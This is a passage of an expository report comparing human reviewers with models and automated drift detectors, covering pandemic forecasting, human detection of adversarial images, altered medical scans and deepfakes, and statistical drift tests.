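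Forecasts of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2020 show how much fresh data mattered. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, which staff do not adjust, gave a final forecast of about −1.0% at an annual rate. The first official estimate was −4.8%, which made the error the largest in the model's history. Private forecasters came closer: one survey in early April gave an average of −3.3%, and another in the week before the official estimate gave −5.3%.

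GDPNow's error came mainly from spending on services, which fell by a record 9.5% in March. The model had March figures for only a few services, such as electricity and restaurant meals. With correct figures for the rest, it would have slightly overestimated the fall in consumer spending. Private forecasters could use the news, unemployment claims and restaurant bookings to fill this gap. When the government published employment figures on 8 May, GDPNow's forecast for the second quarter dropped from −17.6% to −34.9%, much closer to the private forecasts. The human forecasters' advantage seems to have lasted until the data arrived.

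Human judgment also helped less with longer forecasts. For forecasts a year ahead, two of the three models were about as accurate as the firms. News about this month's port closures is little help in predicting trade next spring, and nobody had special knowledge of how the pandemic would develop.

### Forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths

Forecasters of the epidemic itself faced the shift most directly. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, volunteers predicted weekly cases and deaths in both countries between October 2020 and March 2021. The researchers averaged these predictions into a crowd forecast and compared it with an *ensemble*, the median forecast from other teams' models, of which there were about five on average.

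Each forecaster gave ranges as well as a best guess. The researchers scored these with the weighted interval score, which penalises a range for being wide and penalises it much more if the true number falls outside. For a range from l to u that should contain the true number with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which the true number falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. If a forecaster gives a range of 80,000 to 120,000 cases and the true number is 110,000, the score is 40,000. If the true number is 130,000, the score is 40,000 + 20 × 10,000, or 240,000. A more cautious range of 60,000 to 140,000 would score 80,000 in both cases. The full score is a weighted average over many ranges and the best guess.

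The crowd's average score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases two weeks ahead, but 26% worse for deaths. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a model that estimates the delay and the share of patients who die can calculate many of next week's deaths from cases that have already happened. People seem to have found this calculation hard to do by intuition.

Case numbers depended more on things that were difficult to model. In November 2020, cases in Germany began to fall after rising. Neither people nor models foresaw the turn, but the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. The volunteers may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its rules for testing on 11 November. If so, they behaved like Meehl's observer, who knew about the broken leg. They recognised the effect of the lockdown sooner than the models did, but they did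 not predict it.

The crowd was also badly overconfident. At two weeks, its 50% ranges contained the true number of cases 36% of the time, and its 90% ranges 55% of the time. At four weeks, the figures were 5% and 38%. The crowd beat the ensemble on cases because its best guesses were accurate enough to outweigh the penalties for its narrow ranges. A hospital that used these ranges to decide how many beds to keep free would have run out much more often than it expected.

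The 11% difference is based on few people and few events. The median number of forecasters for each prediction was six, and the only two people who took part every week were among the researchers. A few very large errors strongly affected the average scores, so events such as the November turn counted heavily. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also scored the crowd over about ten weeks of the same wave. For German cases, at least one model beat the crowd both one and two weeks ahead. Nobody could have been sure beforehand which model that would be, which is a good reason to compare people with an ensemble.

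*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) did not clearly replicate the result for cases. It reports on a public forecasting tournament with 90 participants, held from May to August 2021. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score for cases was 1.05 times the ensemble's, where lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, which measures errors in proportion to the number of cases, the ratio was 0.91. The crowd tended to predict higher numbers than the ensemble, and the ordinary scale penalizes forecasts that are too high at a peak especially heavily. For deaths, the ratios were 1.06 on the ordinary scale and 0.97 on the logarithmic scale. The ensemble included the crowd's own forecasts, so the true differences may be somewhat larger. The crowd and the ensemble were probably about equally good.

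Bosse and colleagues also tested a method closer to human review. Participants saw a model's estimate of the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects, and could change it for the coming weeks. A simulation then used their estimates to forecast cases and deaths. These forecasts were roughly as good as the participants' direct forecasts for cases, but for deaths they had the worst score of any method, 2.1 times the ensemble's (higher is worse).

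A design flaw may explain much of this. Participants could preview how many cases their changes implied but not how many deaths, and they couldn't change the model's estimate of how many cases led to death. A reviewer who changes a model's inputs should at least be able to see the resulting output before it takes effect.

### What people knew and what they were asked to judge

The table compares the four settings. The entry for the grocer's managers is partly a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not record why managers changed particular orders.

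| Setting | What people knew that the model did not | When they saw results | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | The patients' condition and staff workload | Within hours or days | Stopped the model | Unknown |
| Grocery stock | Probably news of lockdowns and shortages | Within days or weeks | Changed individual orders | Worse than the algorithm |
| Trade forecasts | News and early data from the current quarter | After about two months | Adjusted models' forecasts | Better, for the next quarter only |
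| COVID-19 forecasts | News of lockdowns and testing rules | Every week | Made separate forecasts | Better on cases in one study of two, no better on deaths |

Fast feedback did not guarantee good decisions. The grocer's managers could see the effects of an order within days or weeks and did badly, while the trade forecasters waited two months for official figures and did well. One reason may be that the managers noticed shortages more easily than surpluses, since an empty shelf upsets customers at once and extra tinned tomatoes only take up space. Managers who learned mainly from shortages would tend to order too much, and the grocer's managers did order more than the reconstructed algorithm recommended.

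The results fit better with the explanation that people had newer information than the model. People did best when they knew about a recent event that was not yet reflected in the model's data and that affected the next few weeks or months. Their advantage shrank once the data reflected the event or when the forecast extended further ahead. This supports the defenders' premise that people have information a model lacks. It gives less support to the premise that people understand causes well enough to foresee a new event's consequences, since the crowd in Germany recognised the effect of the lockdown only after cases had begun to fall.

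How well people did also depended on what they were judging. In Germany and Poland, the volunteers' best guesses about cases compared well with the models', but their ranges were far too narrow. The grocer's managers seem to have made the opposite mistake by adding too much safety stock. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to perceive changes in the size of errors than changes in the quantity itself. An organisation could therefore let people correct a forecast but leave software to set the margin for error.

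In the study of Germany and Poland, adding the crowd's forecast to the ensemble of models also improved its predictions of cases at every horizon from one to four weeks. This improvement did not require the crowd to recognise that any model had failed. But the official ensemble, which included the crowd's forecast, was only about as good as the crowd alone one and two weeks ahead, and worse after that.

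Only the Michigan nurses' reports led anyone to stop a model. The forecasters would have adjusted their models in any year, and the grocer's managers changed orders before the pandemic too, so neither group's behaviour proves that they had recognised a faulty system. Everyone also knew that there was a pandemic, which gave reviewers a reason to suspect their models, whereas a changed drug code or a faulty database query comes with no announcement. The pandemic is therefore a much easier test of system-level detection than most shifts would be.

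The pandemic was also only one event, although it affected many models, and people may do worse in other outbreaks. Bosse and colleagues cite research by Farrow and colleagues in which people predicted two US flu seasons better than models did, but were worse than models at predicting the 2014–15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, had begun to spread there only about a year earlier, so most forecasters knew flu far better. If people's advantage comes from experience, it could be smallest when an event is new.

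## Whether people can spot inputs built to fool a classifier

Some people design inputs to fool classifiers, and they can look for changes that reviewers are unlikely to notice. How well reviewers cope with accidental shifts, such as those the pandemic caused for forecasting models, is therefore a poor guide to how well they will cope with adversarial inputs.

Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit. The person in the car might misread the sign in the same way, and then they will neither reject the software's answer nor notice the tampering. If they see an ordinary stop sign, they might still go along with the speed limit on the car's screen. They can also reject it without noticing the tampering, but this only corrects one case. To warn others that someone is attacking the system, they would have to notice that the sign had been altered.

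### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a classifier has mislabelled an image. They showed online participants, usually 200 per experiment, adversarial images from earlier research. Some were abstract patterns that an image-recognition network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were digits, photographs or computer-drawn objects with visible alterations. Participants knew that a machine had given the images surprising labels, and in most experiments they had to guess those labels.

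In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and a random one for each of 48 patterns. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated this average and those for the other experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
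| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
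| Altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone had emphasised a different figure, the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels, 88% of participants did. But two matches in 48 attempts were enough to be counted as above chance, and half of the participants with only one match were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people guessing at random would meet this standard. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, in two versions of the task, none agreed with the machine on as many as half of the images.

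Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In one, 200 people saw ten of the patterns with four labels each, so chance was 25%. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the pattern's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network labelled a bright orange curve a volcano, but the curve could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement was no better than chance for static-like images the researchers generated themselves. People thus seem to use colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, which falls far short of classifying the images as the network does.

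Low agreement is mildly encouraging for human review, because a person who can't see a volcano in an orange curve is unlikely to make the network's mistake. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?", participants chose the network's label for only about 10% of the patterns. But the patterns don't depict anything, so a reviewer would have no correct label to replace the wrong one. The participants also knew that the machine's answers were odd, whereas a reviewer would have to notice this without being told.

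### Small changes that sway people too

Some alterations do influence people, at least slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once. They showed each picture to participants for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted visual processing. The 38 participants then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

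The changes were large enough to see. To check that they did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also showed photographs with the alteration alone flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People made more errors with the original alteration than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what seems to be the same experiment and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations. The alterations also influenced people when both answers were wrong. If the picture showed an aeroplane and the alteration made networks classify it as a dog, people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

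Most reviewers have more than a fifteenth of a second to judge a picture. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the alterations generally don't mislead people who have unlimited time, but Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect even without a time limit. People mistook cats for dogs or dogs for cats in 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of pictures with the control alteration, perhaps because the alteration partly hid the animal.

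Their main experiments used much smaller changes. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even though the photograph sometimes showed something quite different, such as an omelette. With the smallest change, two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people in one of these experiments chose the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the alteration determined some choices and the rest were random, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

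A bias this small would hardly ever make a reviewer call an omelette a cat, and participants made relatively few errors when classifying single altered images. The bias could matter more when a reviewer is already undecided. An alteration that shifts 4% of borderline decisions in the same direction could affect many reviewers' decisions and still be hard to notice in any one reviewer's work.

The older experiments used networks such as AlexNet, from 2012, that are far less capable than those in use in late 2026. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks become more resistant to adversarial changes as their training data grow, and that some already handle certain kinds of image noise better than people do. Current models are therefore probably harder to mislead with small changes than the older experiments suggest.

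Newer models may also make mistakes that people are more likely to share. Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from the convolutional kind of network that Elsayed and colleagues had used with alterations from a newer kind that, like human vision, relies more on shapes and less on textures. Participants found the newer network's alterations more convincing. If models come to process images more as people do, attackers may find them harder to fool, but an input that does fool a model may be more likely to fool the reviewer too.

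### Radiologists and altered scans

An attacker can also change what a picture shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained software to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. They altered 363 images that a diagnostic AI had classified correctly. The AI misclassified 69.1% of the altered versions, including 42 of the 44 from which the software had removed signs of cancer.

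Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real or fake, or said they were unsure. Next, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised before training | Fakes recognised after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
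|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, training raised the share of fakes the radiologists recognised from 46% to 49% but lowered the share of real images they recognised from 83% to 78%. The radiologist with 13 years' experience recognised 14 percentage points more of the fakes but 16 points fewer of the real images, so she became more suspicious without getting better at telling fakes from real images. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved.

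Even the best of these results would be hard to use in a hospital. After training, the radiologist with seven years' experience recognised 70% of fakes and mistook 5% of real images for fakes. At those rates, if an attacker had altered 10 of 10,000 mammograms, she would catch seven and question about 500 genuine ones. She would probably miss more fakes than in the experiment, because people tend to overlook rare targets.

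The radiologists in this study did not diagnose anyone or see the AI's answers. Mirsky and colleagues did ask for diagnoses in *CT-GAN* (2019), which describes software that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. Three radiologists examined 80 scans for about ten minutes each, without knowing that 60 of them were altered. The alterations fooled the radiologists for 99.2% of added cancers and 95.8% of removed ones. Only one radiologist mentioned seeing anything odd, which was noise in a single scan. An AI that had won a million-dollar cancer-screening competition did no better than the radiologists.

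The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones. The warning may not have helped with removed cancers, because the earlier success rate was also 90% by the paper's counts for whole scans. These figures are rough because they come from three radiologists and five scans of each type. The radiologists also mistook many real findings for fakes.

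Crude alterations were much easier to recognise. One of the three radiologists later examined ten scans with real cancers and ten in which software had pasted a picture of a cancer. The radiologist identified all ten fakes but called three of the real cancers fake. In a hospital, mistaking a real cancer for a fake could delay treatment.

Human review offers little protection against such attacks if the radiologist and the AI depend on the same altered scan. Radiologists at work often also have the patient's notes and earlier images. Zhou and colleagues think these would soon expose an image that an attacker had replaced entirely, though a small change to one part would be harder to catch. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners digitally sign every scan, which would let software detect a later change that no radiologist could see.

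### Synthetic faces, voices and text

A *deepfake*, a realistic AI-generated imitation of a person, is usually meant to convince people, while an adversarial input is meant to make a classifier misclassify it. A classifier that labels a synthetic face as a face is correct. Studies of deepfakes therefore test whether people can tell where something came from, which is a different skill from spotting a classifier's error. The two problems overlap when someone submits a fake to a system with human review, such as an online identity check, because the fake may have to get past both the software and the reviewer.

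People are not much better than chance at recognising such fakes. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found average accuracy of 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, where guessing would give 50%. Overall accuracy was 55.5% (interval 48.9% to 62.1%). For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found accuracy of 56.1%, which was reliably above chance. People recognised real faces more accurately than fake ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, found that accuracy varied widely but was mostly close to chance for text, images and voices.

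Training and other help seem to make a modest difference. In *As good as chance*, accuracy was 65.1% in experiments that gave people feedback, AI support or images with exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments designed to improve detection. However, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) describes the results of such attempts as mixed. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not help the listeners tell those voices from real ones.

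Copies of a particular person's voice are especially convincing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants thought a cloned voice and the original belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 people judged 40 human voices and 40 clones. Clones can sound as real as human voices, the study found, but not more real, whereas some AI-generated faces look more real than human faces.

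Pooling people's judgments can make them much more accurate. *Warning*, an earlier study of synthetic speech, measured how reliably listeners rated a fake clip as more suspicious than a real one. Listeners scored 74%, where 50% is chance, and 76% if they had heard examples of fakes first. Averaging many listeners' answers for each clip raised the scores to about 95%. Automated detectors scored 100% on clips like those in their training data but only 25% on unfamiliar ones. An organisation may therefore do much better by sending a suspicious recording to several people instead of one, as long as the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

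New generators can make both people and detectors worse at spotting fakes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested both on silent five-second clips of people speaking, using seven recent video generators. Participants recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two other recent datasets. They still did better than guessing, so the paper is too pessimistic in calling this result near chance. Participants also recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so they called only 24% of those fake, whereas someone who was guessing would call real and synthetic clips fake equally often.

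On the scale used for the speech clips, these answers correspond to a score of at least 64%. The nine detectors scored between 44% and 70%, although they had scored between 76% and 94% on another dataset. They had been trained on older videos in which software altered only the face, so fully generated clips were a distribution shift. People did about as well as the better detectors, but neither did well enough to rely on.

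People seem to spot fakes more easily in live conversation. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of participants who talked to an AI video agent said they had realised it was an AI within ten seconds, and only 1% said they had never realised. Many mentioned unnatural movement or an odd voice. These figures may overstate detection, because the researchers asked participants afterwards how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI, which revealed that it was one. But a reviewer who can ask questions probably has a better chance of spotting a fake than one who sees a five-second clip.

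### Where the human eye helps and where it doesn't

Defenders of human review can point out that most adversarial changes fool the classifier but not a person, who still recognizes an altered stop sign as a stop sign. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that if an attacker adds faint noise to a medical image without changing the visible anatomy, a radiologist should notice that the AI's diagnosis doesn't match the image. The experiments by Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues support part of this argument, since people with enough time mostly recognize what an image shows.

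These experiments don't show that people would then reject the model's answer, because participants never saw one. Peters and Scharlau's participants did follow some wrong advice, but they were already unsure of many answers. Wrong advice should influence people less when they look at a stop sign, which almost everyone recognises at once, than when they look at a faint shadow on a mammogram. Human review is therefore weakest as a defence on difficult cases, where organisations have the most reason to use a model.

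The reviewer also has to see the input. If an attacker changes a few entries in a loan application and the loan officer sees only a risk score, the officer has nothing to compare the score with. Even seeing the full application may not help, because a slightly altered income still looks plausible.

Many systems receive more inputs than people can inspect. A website that receives a million images a day would need about 174 people, each working eight hours without a break, to look at every image for five seconds. If ten of those images were altered, checking a random 1% of the total would give reviewers less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. Checking only the images the classifier is unsure about may not help either. In the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, the network was more than 99% confident in its labels for the abstract patterns.

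Some changes are too small for anyone to see. Zhou and Firestone point out that they may not alter the colour of any pixel on a monitor, so the reviewer sees the original picture. Such changes often stop fooling the classifier when someone rotates or resizes the image, so an attack on a road sign would probably need a visible pattern. Invisible changes are more dangerous where an attacker can send a file directly to the classifier.

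A reviewer who sees the original picture can still correct a wrong label, but will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Counting errors may not reveal the attack either. Suppose a classifier normally mislabels about 200 of every 10,000 images, and an attacker causes ten more errors. The normal count varies by about 14 from one batch to the next, so a total of 210 would not stand out. Pooled reports can reveal a shift that causes thousands of errors, but not an attack targeted at a few images. Detecting that attack would require comparing the files with trusted copies or checking their digital signatures, and software can do both without anyone looking at the pictures.

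## Automated drift detection compared with human review

Some sceptics would also leave the search for distribution shifts to *drift detectors*, software that tests whether a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy have changed since a reference period. A detector doesn't get tired, and it processes every case instead of the 20 a day that one reviewer might see. It combines evidence across cases automatically, so nobody has to file or count reports, and it can raise an alarm before anyone knows the outcomes. On this view, people are bad at watching for rare events but good at working out why something has changed, so they should investigate alarms instead of hunting for failures themselves.

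### Tests on inputs

The simplest detectors compare a recent batch of inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, such as age. For every age z, it takes the share of patients in each sample who are that age or younger, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of the reference sample at or below z, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new sample. Suppose that 60% of the reference patients but only 45% of the new ones are 65 or younger, and that no other age gives a larger gap. D, the largest gap, is then 0.15. With 1,000 reference patients and 100 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 50 new patients, the threshold would be about 0.20, and the same gap would not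 trigger an alarm.

A model with 14 inputs needs 14 such tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes each test less sensitive.

Testing inputs one by one can also miss a change in how they combine. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares whole cases instead. It uses a function κ that measures the similarity of two cases, from nearly 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, estimate it from m reference cases x and n new cases x′:

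MMD² = Σ κ(x_i, x_j) / (m² − m) + Σ κ(x′_i, x′_j) / (n² − n) − 2 Σ κ(x_i, x′_j) / (mn)

The averages within each group leave out comparisons of a case with itself. If pairs of reference cases have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new cases also average 0.6, and pairs with one case from each group average 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this difference, the software mixes the two groups, splits them at random many times and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much.

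### Tests on outputs and disagreement

An X-ray contains too many pixels to test each one for drift. One solution is to test the model's outputs, which summarise each image in a few numbers. If a model usually gives 5% of patients a high probability of pneumonia and this month gives it to 12%, something has changed, even if nobody knows yet which patients have pneumonia.

Ginsberg and colleagues look for shifts that are likely to harm the model's performance. They train a second model to match the first on the training data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the new cases. They repeat this with familiar cases that were not used to train the first model. If the second model disagrees on 12 of 20 new cases but only 3 of 20 familiar ones, the training data constrain the answers to the new cases much less, so the first model's answers to those cases are less trustworthy. The method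 can detect some shifts from as few as ten cases, but it requires training several extra models for each test.

### Tracking accuracy and calibration

Once outcomes are known, software can measure a model's accuracy directly, along with its *calibration*, or how closely predicted risks match actual risks. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 500 patients a 10% risk of death, about 50 of them will probably die.

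Tests on outcomes can detect changes that tests on inputs or outputs miss. Suppose a new drug halves the risk of death for patients who look just the same on admission. The distribution of inputs, P(x), is unchanged, and so are the model's outputs, so those tests should find nothing. But only about 25 of the 500 patients die instead of the expected 50 or so, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce if the model were still right. A hospital that sees 20 patients a day and waits 90 days for each outcome would need about 115 days to collect this evidence.

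*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting faults in medical AI, concludes that because accuracy tracking needs outcomes, it suits periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. In some businesses, outcomes arrive quickly. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that in experiments on supply-chain forecasts, error tracking took 12 days to detect a drift, while statistical tests took six but gave more false alarms. A combination of detectors took 4.2 days on average and found 97.8% of drifts, with a false alarm about once a month.

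### How sample size and threshold affect delay

Suppose a hospital's patients have an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and a shift raises the average to 64. A detector compares the daily or weekly average age with a threshold. The table assumes that patients' ages are independent and that the shift starts at the beginning of a day or week.

| Patients a day | Test | Alarm if average age exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
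|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Daily | 63.3 | 20 days | 1.6 days |
| 100 | Daily | 66.0 | 2 years | 6.3 days |
| 100 | Weekly | 62.3 | 14 years | 7.1 days |
| 20 | Daily | 67.4 | 20 days | 4.4 days |
| 20 | Daily | 73.4 | 2 years | 57 days |
| 20 | Weekly | 65.1 | 14 years | 27 days |

With 100 patients a day, raising the threshold for the daily test from 63.3 to 66.0 makes false alarms far rarer but quadruples the detection delay. The same protection from false alarms adds much more delay at the smaller hospital. Its weekly test detects drift sooner than its stricter daily test because a single day's patients provide too little evidence.

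A detector can do better by carrying evidence over from one day to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the time of the alarm in general as

τ = min{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}

where W_t is a measure of the evidence up to time t, and b is a threshold that controls false alarms. In the larger hospital, W_t could start at zero and grow each day by the amount that the average age exceeds 62, shrinking when the average is lower but never falling below zero. With b at about five years, false alarms would still occur only once every two years or so, but the average delay would fall from 6.3 days to about three.

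Many detectors in use are less carefully tuned. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five of them on census data for 30 simulated days without any drift. One was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a measurement into bins and adds up

(q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

over all the bins, where p_i is bin i's share of the reference sample and q_i is its share of the new batch. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2. With batches of 50 people, this rule gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Small batches cause this problem because the index is never negative, so random differences between bins add up instead of cancelling out. With ten bins and a large reference sample, its average without any drift is about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for a batch of 50.

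The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best in Singh's comparison. It gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 60, and it raised an alarm on up to 90% of days when Singh increased people's ages in the data. Maximum mean discrepancy also gave few false alarms but missed almost every shift, even a 20-year increase in age, perhaps because Singh used its default settings. The published counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the experiment doesn't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

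### Harmless changes and false reassurance

An alarm about inputs shows that something has changed, but the model may still work well. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from some viewing angles and tested it on others. The detector detected the shift, but the model was as accurate as before. They also found that the sixes in the standard training set of a famous collection of handwritten digits lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, although researchers had long treated the two sets as random samples of the same data.

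In the worst case, a drift test raises an alarm every time. *McUDI* (2024) reports an experiment on predicting disk failures in which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs flagged drift in every period that had none. Acting on its alarms would have meant retraining the model every time, which can be done without a detector.

Input tests alone can also make harmful and harmless changes look equally serious. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop, based on their age and recent page visits. In one case, the shop runs an advertising campaign for young people, so its customers become younger but still behave as the model predicts. In another, a competitor launches a product that young people prefer, so young customers visit fewer pages and become more likely to leave than the model predicts. Both events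 change the inputs, but only the second makes the model's predictions wrong.

Accuracy tracking can also mislead if nobody updates the sample. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men. Each month, staff check the model's answers for 90 men and ten women. If it is wrong about seven of the men and two of the women, its error rate is 9%. If the hospital's patients then become 90% women but staff keep checking the same mixture, they will still find an error rate of 9%, although the real one has risen to about 19%. A test on inputs would show that the sample no longer represents the patients, so each kind of monitoring can catch problems the other misses.

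### Trials on images

Rabanser and colleagues altered pictures of digits and everyday objects in ten ways, such as adding random noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The best detector tested the model's output probabilities one by one, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. From 100 images, it detected 82% of strong shifts but 14% of weak ones, and even from 10,000 it detected only 54% of weak shifts.

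When a shift altered one image in ten, the detector caught it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. With 10,000 images, it also caught 90% of shifts that introduced adversarial images. But at least a tenth of the images in those tests were adversarial, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch an attacker who alters ten images in a million.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of retinas rather than artificially altered simple pictures. A model that looked for diabetic eye disease caught between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in who attends a clinic could make it much less reliable. The researchers simulated shifts by drawing all the new images from one group of patients or one grade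 of image quality.

The best detector tested was a network trained to tell old images from new ones. If it can tell them apart better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets must differ. The table gives the share of shifts it detected after training on 1,000 images from each set, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| New images | Tested on 50 | Tested on 100 | Tested on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
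| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataracts | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of the lowest acceptable quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The delay is longer than the column headings suggest, because the clinic must also collect the 1,000 new images for training, which takes 20 days at 50 images a day. Photographs too poor to interpret were much easier to recognise, and 150 from each set were enough.

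When all the new patients were women, a detector trained on 1,000 images flagged the shift no more often than its false alarm rate. With 30,000 training images, it flagged the shift 79% of the time. Human reviewers could not have seen this change, because experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. But the shift would have done little damage, since the model caught 66% of serious cases in both sexes. Koch and colleagues recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate.

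### COVID-19 in chest X-rays and hospital records

Kore and colleagues tested drift detection methods on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for identifying 14 conditions. The model's average ability to rank patients barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a method that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay.

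It is unclear whether the detector found a failure. The model had no category for COVID-19, so its accuracy on the 14 older conditions could have stayed the same even though it could not identify the new disease. In that case, the stable score was falsely reassuring. But the detector may also have responded to the fall in patients with other illnesses, which would not necessarily make the model less accurate. Kore and colleagues used another program to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the shift could have affected that program too.

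They write that both the unusual pattern in the lungs and the drop in other patients "were obvious to human radiologists". They didn't measure when any radiologist noticed, so this isn't a fair comparison, but their remark suggests that the detector was no faster than people at detecting one of the largest shifts in recent medical history.

For subtler shifts, the detector needed many images. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with X-rays of men. In samples of 500, the detector found no significant difference even with half the images replaced, but in samples of 4,000 it found one once 40% were replaced. The hospital group averaged about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month, and a small clinic would need much longer. Sensitivity also varied by age group. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in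 those over 65 only when it reached 30%.

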